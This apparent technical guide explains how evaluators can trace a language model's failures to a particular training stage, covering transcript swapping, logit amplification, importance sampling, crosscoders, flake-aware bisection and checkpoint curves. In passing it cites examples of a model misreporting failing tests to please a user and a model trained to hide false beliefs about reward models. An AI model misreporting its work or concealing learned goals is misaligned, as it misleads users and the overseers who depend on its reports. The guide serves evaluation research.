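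The borrowed text weakens this inference. The test measures how often the starting checkpoint would fail if it got that far, but not how often it gets there. The text may also contain the cause of the failure. Suppose the RL model wrote "The tests still fail, but the user is hoping for good news" just before the cut. The starting checkpoint might then misreport because it is following that sentence, which it would never have written itself.

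Swapping in both directions helps to separate these cases. The table gives invented misreporting rates, as percentages of runs that reach the report.

| What RL changed | Starting checkpoint throughout | Starting checkpoint continues RL transcript | RL model continues earlier transcript | RL model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at this step | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The report itself | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
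| The text leading up to it | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |

An evaluator who ran only the conditions in the second and fourth columns could not tell the first row from the last. When the starting checkpoint rarely reaches the step on its own, the evaluator can instead cut the RL transcripts at several earlier points and have the checkpoint continue from each. If it misreports 5% of the time when continuing from a cut before the sentence about good news and 40% from a cut after it, that sentence is the one to examine.

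*Sparse but Critical* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens. It finds that RL substantially changes token probabilities at only a small fraction of positions. It then inserts a few of the RL model's tokens into the base model's responses to see whether accuracy rises, and does the reverse to see whether it falls. An evaluator could run the same experiment but measure how often a failure occurs instead of accuracy.

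Two controls are necessary. The first is to run the RL model again from the same cuts, because failure is unusually likely in contexts taken from failed transcripts. If the RL model fails again in only 60% of these runs, the starting checkpoint's failure rate should be compared with 60%. The second is to have the starting checkpoint continue some transcripts in which the RL model succeeded. If it does badly on those too, the unfamiliar style may be confusing it. With an agent, the evaluator also has to restore the files and tool outputs as they were at the cut.

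### Scoring one transcript under both models

A model can score a text without generating anything. The evaluator feeds in the failed transcript, and at each position the model assigns a probability to the transcript's next token. Doing this with both the base and fine-tuned models shows at which tokens their probabilities differ.

Suppose a question leaves out the price of a cinema ticket and the RL model invents one. The RL model and the starting checkpoint give similar probabilities to most of the response. After the words "The ticket price is", however, the RL model gives 90% to a dollar sign and 4% to "not", as in "not given", while the starting checkpoint gives 30% and 65%. The starting checkpoint would invent a price about three times in ten from this point, which suggests that RL amplified an existing failure. If it had given the dollar sign 0.01%, a search by sampling would probably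 have missed the failure.

A failed response is nearly always more probable under the RL model that wrote it than under the starting checkpoint, so this difference alone is weak evidence that RL introduced the failure. The log ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over responses sampled from the RL model, cannot be negative, and even harmless rewording produces a gap. The evaluator should also score some passing responses and look for a gap specific to the failures. The probability of one exact response is also a poor guide to the failure rate, because the starting checkpoint may often invent a price in other words.

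*Rebellious Student* (2026) used token probabilities to argue that RL can produce new behaviour. It took 30 mathematics problems that the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts and marked the positions where the base and trained models' predictions differed by more than a set amount. At these positions, the model trained with an RL variant called RLRT sometimes favoured tokens that the base model had given a probability below 0.1%. It did this over ten times as often as the other trained models. Repeated sampling from the base model could still produce one such token, which should appear about once in a thousand tries or less, but three in a row would appear at most once in a billion. However, an unlikely token may begin an ordinary step in unusual words, so token probabilities alone don't show that the reasoning was new.

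### Signals that predict negative flips

If the models' scores differ most on prompts where performance gets worse, an evaluator could use them to choose which prompts to rerun. Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates within model families, such as Llama 3 to 3.1, using six benchmarks that covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. They measured three kinds of change between versions: how much less probability one model assigns to the other's response (likelihood drift), how much the two models' token probabilities differ, and how much the internal representation of the text changes. They counted a measure as useful only if it improved on predictions based on the new model's confidence in its own answer.

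No signal worked on every task. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and was usually sufficient on school mathematics. Likelihood drift and divergence helped most often on code, and on the harder MATH problems they helped in three of the five updates. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu suggest that a multiple-choice answer depends on one choice, which confidence captures, while a program that the model writes fluently and confidently can fail because of an error anywhere in it.

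How hard the old model found a question also only partly predicted whether it would become a negative flip. Sheng and Lu measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen non-flip, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking questions by the old model's lack of confidence gave 0.74 to 0.84 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, a small set of coding problems.

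These figures assume that someone already knows which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC for predicting flips on MMLU-Pro from the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old model. In one update on HumanEval, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points and caught 29% of the flips, while selecting prompts by confidence caught none. That 29% is at most five flips, since no update had more than 17 on that benchmark.

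Each label in the study came from one response per model at temperature 0, so some of the flips are near-ties that a tiny change in probabilities would reverse. Low confidence would predict those flips even if the model had lost no ability. The updates also combined many training changes. An evaluator can use these signals to decide what to rerun first, but a high score is not evidence that RL caused a failure.

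### Amplifying the difference between two models

For rare failures, Goodfire's researchers exaggerate what training changed. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token a score, called a logit. Their method samples from

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before),

where α sets the strength. Suppose the odds of complying with a harmful request were 1 to 20,000 before RL and 1 to 1,000 after it, a 20-fold rise, and that they depend on a single token. With α = 1, the method multiplies the odds by 20 again, to 1 to 50. With α = 2 they become 1 to 2.5, and a handful of samples will show the behaviour.

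In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 runs. Amplification raised the rate to 1 in 30. In the OLMo 2 test, the model still refused in all 50,000 runs after the first 5% of the RLVR run, but the amplified version complied in 1 run in 25. Here amplification predicted a failure that appeared in ordinary sampling only later in training.

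Goodfire warns that the method overstates how common a behaviour is and should be used only to find it. The OLMo 2 result used α = 20, which moves the logits 21 times as far from the earlier model as training did. A failure that appears only at such a setting may never occur in the RL model, so the evaluator should reproduce it there before attributing it to RL.

Other researchers have turned exaggerated models into estimates of real failure rates. One approach is importance sampling, which samples failures where they are common and then weights each by how likely it is under the model of interest. For a failure that RL made more frequent, the RL model can supply the samples:

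earlier failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *P*₀(*y*)/*P*₁(*y*), summed over the failed responses *y*,

where *n* is the number of responses sampled from the RL model, and *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities of a response before and after RL. If 24 of 300 responses fail and each is 400 times less likely under the starting checkpoint, the estimate is 0.08/400, or 1 in 5,000. Sampling the starting checkpoint 300 times would miss a failure that rare 94% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model in a similar way. It estimates rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples and matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer.

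Importance sampling can count only the failures it samples. If the starting checkpoint fails in ways that the RL model rarely does, the estimate of the checkpoint's failure rate will usually be too low, and the evaluator may report that RL introduced a failure that it only amplified.

A second approach estimates a rare failure rate by extrapolating from models that fail more often. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant, measure the failure rate at several mixtures where it is high, and follow the trend back to the original model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one such measurement. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords without leaking timing information. Two thousand runs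 each of the base and fine-tuned models typically showed no failures, so it was unclear whether fine-tuning had helped. They then amplified the difference between the two models, moving away from the fine-tuned model and past the base model, until 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

ALE then calculates the slope, which is how fast the failure rate falls on the way back toward the base model. It uses the token probabilities of the 124 failures, which show how much less likely each failure becomes as α decreases. The measurement was 4.5 steps beyond the base model. If each step back divided the rate by six, for example, the base model would fail about once in 26,000 runs.

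Across 41 tests with known answers, 37 estimates were within a factor of three, which is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 5%. In one coding task, importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate because the amplified samples contained none of the failing programs that the target model wrote. Extrapolation was 31% too high. For an earlier checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run, tested on the same task, the samples covered 90% of the failures. Importance sampling was then 32% too high, and extrapolation gave five times the true rate. When the two estimates disagree widely, the evaluator should trust neither without more samples drawn directly from the target model. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one base model, on short pieces of code, and their method is designed for training that makes a failure rarer. If RL made a failure more common, the evaluator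 would amplify beyond the RL model and extrapolate back to the starting checkpoint.

Output scores (logits) can also point to changes that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) notes that benchmarks written by people cover only the risks those people had in mind. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models over unrelated web text and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position. The most frequent tokens in these lists hint at what the model learned in training. The researchers tried this on a Llama model that others had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. They found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" for a belief that reward models like chocolate in every recipe.

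Some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about technology discussions. The choice of text also matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish responses appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text. The method provides topics for new prompts, but the evaluator still has to run those prompts on both models to see whether either fails.

### Comparing internal features

Fine-tuning may visibly change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, before it visibly changes the model's outputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random text. The difference often indicates the subject of the fine-tuning, and scaling it up and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations makes that model write text like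 its training data. Kocher and colleagues found that the difference becomes less informative when developers mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning, as they usually would in practice.

A crosscoder compares the two models in more detail. It is a separate network that learns to describe both models' activations with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to Python code or to expressions of doubt. If a feature matters in the RL model but hardly at all in the starting checkpoint, RL may have created or strengthened it. To test whether the feature contributes to the failure, the evaluator can steer the model by turning the feature up or down and check whether the failure rate changes with it.

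Crosscoders have often missed changes that researchers knew were there. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several designs on ten models with known, narrow fine-tuning. A design that reserves part of the feature list for differences found a relevant feature in all ten models. An earlier design with dedicated features succeeded in six, and two standard versions in five and four. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that training the feature-finding network directly on the difference between the two models' activations revealed many more chat-specific features than a crosscoder did.

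*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, instead tracks how features change as researchers switch the model and the dataset separately. This isolates the effect of training more clearly but requires both checkpoints and the data used to train them. During RL, the model generates much of its own training text, so the developer would have to save its responses.

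These methods take a lot of computation for what they add. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model asked to describe the differences between two models' responses did about as well as a feature-based method. Sampling the starting checkpoint directly is still the better test. A feature that appears only after RL is weak evidence that RL introduced the failure, because the starting checkpoint may produce the same failure through other features.

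### What RL can reinforce

A search that finds nothing does not show whether the failure was absent before RL or just very rare. RL can reward a behaviour only if the model generates it, but even a very rare behaviour can appear during training, because the model generates far more responses than an evaluator will sample. In Wang and Chen's experiment on school mathematics, 210 training steps with 2,560 responses each came to about 540,000 responses. If the starting checkpoint produced some behaviour once in 10,000 responses, RL would have had about 50 chances to reward it even if the rate never rose. An evaluator with 300 samples would almost certainly have seen none.

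*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RL mostly reweights what a model already does. It compares base and RL models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* responses is correct. RL models did better with few attempts, but base models caught up as *k* grew. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises the success rate to 80% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 40%, but with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL model will solve only one.

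Yue and colleagues conclude that all of the RL models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. Pass@k is imperfect evidence for this because it also counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yang's step-by-step check of solutions, described earlier, avoids this problem, and there too the RL models rarely solved problems that their starting checkpoints could not.

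Pass@k can only compare models as they are, but Clay and colleagues changed how likely a behavior was before RL. During RL, they rewarded four models for producing one exact movie quote, with no partial credit. Beforehand, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quote more likely and another to suppress it. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples in which each copy produced the quote before and after RL.

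| Model | Unmodified | Made more likely | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 → 99.9 | 28.75 → 99.6 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 → 10.0 | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 → 0.71 | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

RL made the quote nearly universal where it had already appeared in 3.5% of responses, but the quote never appeared after RL if it had been absent before. In the Qwen3-1.7B run, the rate rose from 0.48% to 10%. Clay and colleagues describe that run as a complete failure, but an evaluator tracking an unwanted behaviour would call the rise a serious amplification. The quote is an artificial target, but a reward that accidentally favours a bad behaviour should affect that behaviour in the same way.

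Failures can also persist through RL. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen found phrases that mark failing responses in 5% to 7% of responses throughout training, while accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2% to 47%. Most of the early rise in accuracy probably came from learning the answer format, which the base model rarely produced.

Wang and Chen argue that the model could have fixed these failures, because for 46% of the affected questions another response to the same question was correct. But at 44% accuracy, the rate for responses without the phrases, four other attempts at a question of average difficulty would include a correct one about 90% of the time. The phrases are therefore partly a sign of hard questions. Some are also a sign of missing skills. Qwen3-4B failed in all 56 responses containing "the inverse of A", but after further pretraining on text with such phrases,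 it succeeded in about half of the responses containing that phrase. On MATH-500, RL barely changed the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at least once in 32 attempts, which was 91.2% for the base model and 90.6% after RL.

### When RL goes beyond its starting point

Some RL recipes do seem to extend what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies RL. This raised pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But the teacher supplied the new reasoning patterns, so the result does not show that RL found them by itself.

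Wang and Chen also cite ProRL, an unusually long RL run, as evidence that more training can extend a model's limits. Yang's physics results for ProRL v2, described earlier, are ambiguous on this point because they depend on how unfinished responses are counted.

Partial credit can also help RL reinforce behaviour that is rare in the base model. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for coming close to the movie quote, its success rate rose to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit also raised its success rate on the competition problem to 92%. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model, but their results support a weaker claim, because the success rates started at about 0.5% for the quote and 4% for the problem. A thousand samples would almost certainly have revealed either one. When they first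 suppressed the right answer to the problem, the model never gave it after RL, even with partial credit, although it relearned some of the intermediate steps.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, explain mathematically why the type of reward matters. A response is like a combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each. A model with no useful starting knowledge may need on the order of 10²⁰ attempts if the reward only shows whether the whole combination is right, but 200 are enough if it shows whether each dial is right. For *N* tokens with *k* choices each, the number of reward checks can grow as *k*^*N* with a reward for the final answer, but only as *N* × *k* with a reward at every step. If the base model already produces the right response with probability *a*, the number of checks needed with a final-answer reward grows roughly as 1/*a*.

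They call this the base model barrier, and prove that in the worst case no training algorithm can avoid it with final-answer rewards alone. The proof covers a simplified model that trains only its last layer and has one right response per prompt, so it gives no exact threshold for a real language model. It is still a reason to ask the developer whether the reward depended only on final results or also on intermediate steps. If it depended only on final results and specifically favoured the failure, a failure that 300 earlier samples missed was probably already present at a low rate. If intermediate steps were also rewarded, RL could have assembled the failure from parts that the starting checkpoint never combined.

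The barrier applies to behaviour that the model has to produce before the reward can reinforce it. RL can also damage a skill without rewarding any particular failure. Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, and its score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. The model already got 14% of the GSM8K problems wrong before this training, so RL amplified an existing failure on the benchmark as a whole, but it may well have introduced the failure on problems that the model had reliably solved.

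## Locating the stage with intermediate checkpoints

Comparing the starting checkpoint with the finished model shows how much the failure rate changed over an RL run. Checkpoints saved during the run can show when it changed, and checkpoints from earlier stages can show whether the change began before RL. Programmers search a program's past versions in a similar way to find the change that made a test fail.

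### Bisection in software

Suppose a test passes on version 0 of a program and fails on version 1,000. A programmer can find the change responsible by first testing version 500. If the test fails there, the fault came in at version 500 or earlier; otherwise it came in later. The programmer then discards the half of the history that has been ruled out and tests the middle of what is left, so about ten tests are enough to narrow the search to a single version. This method is called bisection, and the version-control program Git has had a command for it since 2005.

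A flaky test can lead the search to the wrong version. Suppose version 700 broke the program, but the test on version 500 fails by chance. The programmer then discards versions 501 to 1,000, which include version 700. The next tests, on versions 250, 375 and so on, all pass, so the search wrongly identifies version 500 as the cause. Dorward, Johnston and colleagues (2021) point out in *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding*, a set of slides from Google, that once the search has reduced a version's probability to zero, later tests can't raise it. If a test wrongly fails 10% of the time and the search tests five good versions, the chance of at least one false failure is 41%.

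The simplest fix is to rerun each failed test and accept the failure only if the test fails, say, three times in a row. In this example, that lowers the chance of a mistake to 0.5%. But *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) reports that at Google, accuracy levels off as reruns increase, while the compute they use keeps rising.

### Google's Flake Aware Culprit Finding

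The FACF method keeps a probability that each version introduced the failure, and never discards a version because of a single failure. It also keeps a probability that no version did and the original failure was a fluke.

Suppose there are four suspect versions, and the test wrongly fails 10% of the time on a good version. The search starts with a prior, which here gives 20% to each version and 20% to "no culprit". Google's production system uses a prior that gives more weight to changes in files the test depends on closely, and it sets the chance of "no culprit" from the test's history.

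After each run, FACF multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the result would be if that possibility were true. If version 2 fails, this likelihood is 1 for culprits 1 and 2, since the method assumes that a broken program always fails, and 0.1 for the other three possibilities, since the failure would then be a fluke. FACF then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Under the same assumption, a pass rules out the tested version and all earlier ones as culprits.

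To choose the next version to test, FACF adds up the probabilities from the earliest version until the total reaches 50%. It tests the version where that happens, or the one just before it if that version could still be the culprit or come after it. The table shows the probabilities in this example as percentages.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | No culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
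| Before any run | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Version 2 fails | 43.5 | 43.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Version 1 passes | 0 | 76.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Version 2 fails again | 0 | 97.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If version 2 had passed on its second run, version 3, version 4 and "no culprit" would each have risen to 33.3%. Plain bisection would have discarded all three after the first failure.

Henderson and colleagues compared FACF with bisection on 13,600 test breakages at Google, about 60% of which had a real culprit. On those, bisection without reruns found the right version about 96.1% of the time. The production version of FACF did so about 97.5% of the time, making roughly a third fewer errors. FACF had a much larger advantage on the other 40%, where the failure was a fluke. Bisection without reruns needed the fewest test runs overall, followed by the production version of FACF.

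The comparison may slightly favour FACF. Google's production system, which is a version of FACF, proposed the culprits in the dataset, and extensive reruns then checked them. If the system proposed the wrong version for a breakage, that breakage probably had no confirmed culprit and was left out of the dataset.

### Updating on a failure rate

FACF is unsuitable for most language models because it places the change that caused a failure after any checkpoint that passes even once. If RL raised a failure rate from 5% to 20%, a checkpoint from after the change would still pass 80% of its runs, and the first pass would make FACF place the change too late.

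*Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a tool that allows for failures both before and after the change. Its example is a machine-learning system that used to pass a test 95% of the time and now passes 75%. The tool updates probabilities in the same way as FACF, but each result changes them only by the ratio of the two rates.

Suppose the failure rate is 5% before the change and 20% after it, and a checkpoint from the middle of the RL run fails 4 of 20 runs. Each failure is four times as likely after the change (0.20/0.05), and each pass is 0.84 times as likely (0.80/0.95). Together, the results favour "after" by

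(0.20/0.05)⁴ × (0.80/0.95)¹⁶ = 256 × 0.064, or about 16 to 1.

If the training run has eight equal intervals and the change was equally likely to fall in any of them, the probability for each of the four intervals before this checkpoint rises from 12.5% to about 24%, and the probability for each of the four after it falls to about 1.4%. Two failures in 20 would have favoured a change before the checkpoint by only 1.4 to 1, so the evaluator would have needed more runs.

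The evaluator usually doesn't know the two rates, so *Git Bayesect* gives each one a beta distribution. For every possible change point, it pools the runs on either side and calculates how well a single rate explains each pool. It assumes that runs are independent and that there is exactly one change point. The second assumption is harder to defend for a training run.

### Where the analogy breaks

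Bisection can find the code change that broke a test, but an RL run adjusts the weights a little at every step, so a failure rate can drift without any single step being responsible. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether models could recall which of several names went with which task after some distracting text. In an Olmo 3 model trained on code with RL directly from the base model, accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. Bisecting that run with a pass mark of 55% would have identified a different step than a pass mark of 57%.

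Failure rates can also rise and fall during training. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied unintended habits that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data, such as giving very short answers in Malay. The researchers asked the same questions with and without the feature that triggers each habit, and measured the difference in how often the habit appeared. They did this after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Some habits grew stronger between stages and others grew weaker, but they generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict how a habit would change. Bisection assumes that a failure stays once it appears. If a rate goes from 5% to 25%, back to 8% and then up to 20%, bisection will find one of the two rises and miss the other.

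The third difficulty is that a failure may depend on two stages. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL on a 30B model from three SFT checkpoints, saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the SFT data. The runs that started from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints eventually collapsed. They collapsed during RL, but whether a run collapsed depended on how long SFT had lasted. Someone who blamed only RL would miss one available fix, which is to stop SFT at a different point.

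A failure rate measured at the end of SFT may not indicate how SFT will affect the results of RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites evidence that an SFT checkpoint with higher accuracy can produce a weaker final model after identical RL. Suppose a base model has a 5% failure rate that stays the same after SFT alone or RL alone, but rises to 30% when RL follows SFT. The checkpoints would correctly show that the rate rose during RL, but only another training run, with RL applied directly to the base model, could show that the increase also depended on SFT.

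### Measuring the whole curve

Most training runs have far fewer checkpoints than a program has versions, so the evaluator can usually measure the failure rate at every stage boundary and at several points within RL. The table gives invented results for 400 prompts, with one response per prompt from each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Failures in 400 | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
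| Base model | 20 | 5.0 | 3.3–7.6 |
| After SFT | 22 | 5.5 | 3.7–8.2 |
| After DPO (RL step 0) | 21 | 5.3 | 3.5–7.9 |
| RL step 200 | 26 | 6.5 | 4.5–9.4 |
| RL step 400 | 47 | 11.8 | 9.0–15.3 |
| RL step 600 | 66 | 16.5 | 13.2–20.5 |
| RL step 800 | 79 | 19.8 | 16.1–23.9 |
| RL step 1,000 | 82 | 20.5 | 16.8–24.7 |

The rate rose during RL, mostly between steps 200 and 800. If the evaluator assumes one sudden change, as *Git Bayesect* does, the probability of a jump between steps 200 and 400 is over 90%. But a single jump there would mean a rate of about 17% at every later checkpoint, or 69 expected failures at step 400, and the observed 47 is nearly three standard deviations lower. The high probability means only that a single jump, if there was one, most likely happened between those steps.

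An S-shaped curve fits better:

rate at step *t* = *L* + (*H* − *L*) / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)/*w*)),

where *L* and *H* are the rates before and after the rise, *m* is its midpoint and *w* measures how gradual it is. With *L* = 5.3%, *H* = 20.8%, *m* = 430 and *w* = 100, the curve passes within about one standard error of every RL checkpoint. The middle 80% of the rise takes 4.4 × *w*, or about 440 steps. The developer can then compare that stretch with the training logs, to see whether the reward, the prompts or the length of responses changed at the same time. A match is a lead and not proof, since many things change together during RL.

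If the points are too noisy to distinguish a jump from a curve, the evaluator should report only the range of steps over which the rate rose. Testing more checkpoints from the steepest stretch will narrow that range, and collecting more responses will narrow the intervals. Loading a large model takes time, so collecting all the responses from one checkpoint before moving to the next is efficient. Dorward and colleagues give a similar warning about FACF, which can take longer than bisection when versions are slow to prepare, because it visits more of them.

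Measuring at every stage boundary also helps avoid attributing one stage's effects to another. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 1.59 on a benchmark of how-to instructions after pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after post-training. Anyone who compared only the first and last scores would credit post-training with an improvement that came entirely from midtraining.

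*Coopshift* applied the same approach to cooperation in repeated games, using seven model families, each with a base, an SFT and a later checkpoint. Showing a model 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points at the last checkpoint. About 70% of the growth in this effect had appeared by the end of SFT. The remaining 3 points don't isolate the effect of RL, because the last checkpoint in several families, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, was a DPO model. The models also played against copies of themselves, so each stage changed the opponents as well as the player.

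### Including a true pre-RL checkpoint

The first checkpoint saved during RL cannot replace the one RL started from. If the evaluator had begun at step 400 in the table, more than 40% of the rise would already have happened, and the evaluator could not have told whether RL or an earlier stage had caused that part.

A published checkpoint may be the wrong model even if it has the right name. Yahia and colleagues noticed that the main release of OLMo 2 1B did not match the final checkpoint of the midtraining run it supposedly came from. They suggest this may explain part of the difference in performance at the start of post-training. For the 7B and 13B versions, the developers merged several midtraining runs before SFT, so the saved checkpoints of any one run lead up to a model that SFT did not start from.

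An evaluator can check ancestry by comparing weights. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2 1B's training from the end of pretraining through midtraining, SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR. Before starting, the researchers compared four blocks of weights in their downloaded checkpoint with the public release and found them identical bit for bit. They saved a checkpoint every 200 RL steps. Such a rerun gives an evaluator a complete set of checkpoints with a known starting point. Its results apply to the original model only if the two runs behave alike.

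### What a flat rate rules out

If the failure rate is 20% at step 0 and stays near 20% throughout RL, that is good evidence that RL neither introduced nor amplified the failure on these prompts, provided the confidence intervals are narrow enough. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's recall test, OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 trials as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. The last two counts are nearly equal, but taken alone they are compatible with a rise of up to about 3.5 percentage points during RL.

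Intermediate checkpoints only slightly improve the estimate of how much the failure rate changed during RL. If the evaluator tests 400 responses at each end of RL and the true failure rate is 20%, the standard error of the change is 2.8 percentage points. Adding four checkpoints in between and fitting a straight line lowers it to 2.4. Testing the same number of extra responses at the two ends instead would lower it to 1.6, so intermediate checkpoints are mainly useful for locating when a change happened.

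A flat average can hide opposite changes on different prompts, as in earlier examples, or within a single task. For example, if the model reaches the difficult step in 25% of runs before RL and 50% after, while its failure rate at that step falls from 40% to 20%, the overall failure rate is 10% both times. The evaluator should therefore plot a separate curve for each group of prompts and record how far each run got.

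The failure rate might also have fallen without some part of the RL recipe. Suppose training on mathematics problems makes a model more careful, which alone would cut its rate of invented figures from 20% to 10%, but the reward for always giving a number raises the rate back to 20%. The curve would be flat even though changing the reward would halve the failure rate. Checkpoints from a single run cannot show this, because none comes from a run with a different reward.

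Finally, a flat failure rate rules out only the RL run that the evaluator measured as the source. Developers often generate SFT data with another model, and if that model acquired the failure during RL, SFT can pass it to the new model before the new model's own RL begins.

### When only the final model is available

An outside evaluator with access only to the finished model can measure how often a failure occurs and find what triggers it, but cannot tell which training stage caused it. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" in all 20 runs of "Is 2+5=7?" but never when the question began with "Isn't". This sensitivity to wording suggests that the model learned a habit from training examples, but does not show whether those examples came from SFT or RL. The researchers found similar habits in several closed models, but traced them to training data only in Tülu 3,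 whose data are public.

The best option is to ask the developer to run the test suite on its checkpoints. The evaluator should supply the prompts, settings and grader, and ask for the raw responses from checkpoints at every stage boundary and at a few points within RL. Withholding some prompts until the developer has named the checkpoints makes it harder for the developer to pick checkpoints that give a convenient answer.

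If the developer refuses, the evaluator can run the suite on an open model family with a similar recipe. This shows whether such a recipe can produce the failure, which is weaker evidence than testing the model's own earlier checkpoints. A released base model from the same family as the final model is a closer substitute, but comparing the two does not separate the effects of the later training stages, and some developers do not release a base model. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no public one.

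The table lists some model families whose checkpoints an evaluator can download.

| Family | Public checkpoints | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | Base, SFT, DPO and RL, with intermediate checkpoints | Measuring every boundary and points within stages |
| Tülu 3, 8B to 405B | SFT, DPO and RLVR, from Llama 3.1 base models | Isolating RLVR from DPO |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Base, SFT and RL | Isolating RL from SFT |
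| InternLM2 7B and Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Base, SFT and RL from human feedback | Isolating RL from SFT |
| SmolLM2 1.7B and Zephyr 7B | Base, SFT and DPO | Studying failures that appear without RL |
| Olmicro, 275M to 2.7B | Base training only | Dating a failure within base training |

Olmo 3 is the most useful of these for studying RL. According to its 2025 blog post on Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) continued one 32B RL run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. An evaluator can therefore compare the same model before and after the extra RL. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin and Apertus as other families that publish the data behind their intermediate stages.

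Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, announced the newest set of intermediate checkpoints, 1,707 across five model sizes. None comes from SFT or RL, but the models are small enough for an evaluator with modest hardware to run those stages and save as many checkpoints as needed.

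## Retraining with one ingredient changed

Checkpoints can show that a failure rate rose between steps 200 and 800 of an RL run, but not why, because many things change together during training. To find the cause, a developer can retrain from the starting checkpoint with one ingredient changed. If the failure no longer appears, the original ingredient was necessary for it, at least given the rest of the recipe. Training two copies of one checkpoint this way is a fork experiment, and the next section describes one that Anthropic ran.

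### The arms and what each isolates

In the earlier example, a developer rewards correct answers to mathematics problems, and the finished model makes up a number when a question leaves one out. The table gives hypothetical failure rates for several versions ("arms") of the training, each averaged over several runs.

| Arm | Failure rate (%) | What the arm isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 20 | The rate before RL |
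| Original RL recipe, run again | 60 | Whether the failure comes back |
| Fine-tuning on the checkpoint's own correct answers to the same prompts | 28 | Practice on these problems without RL |
| RL with a constant reward | 20 | Anything in the training besides the reward |
| RL with a random reward | 23 | RL updates that carry no information about correctness |
| RL without the competition problems | 45 | The contribution of one environment |
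| RL with a corrected reward | 18 | The fault in the reward |

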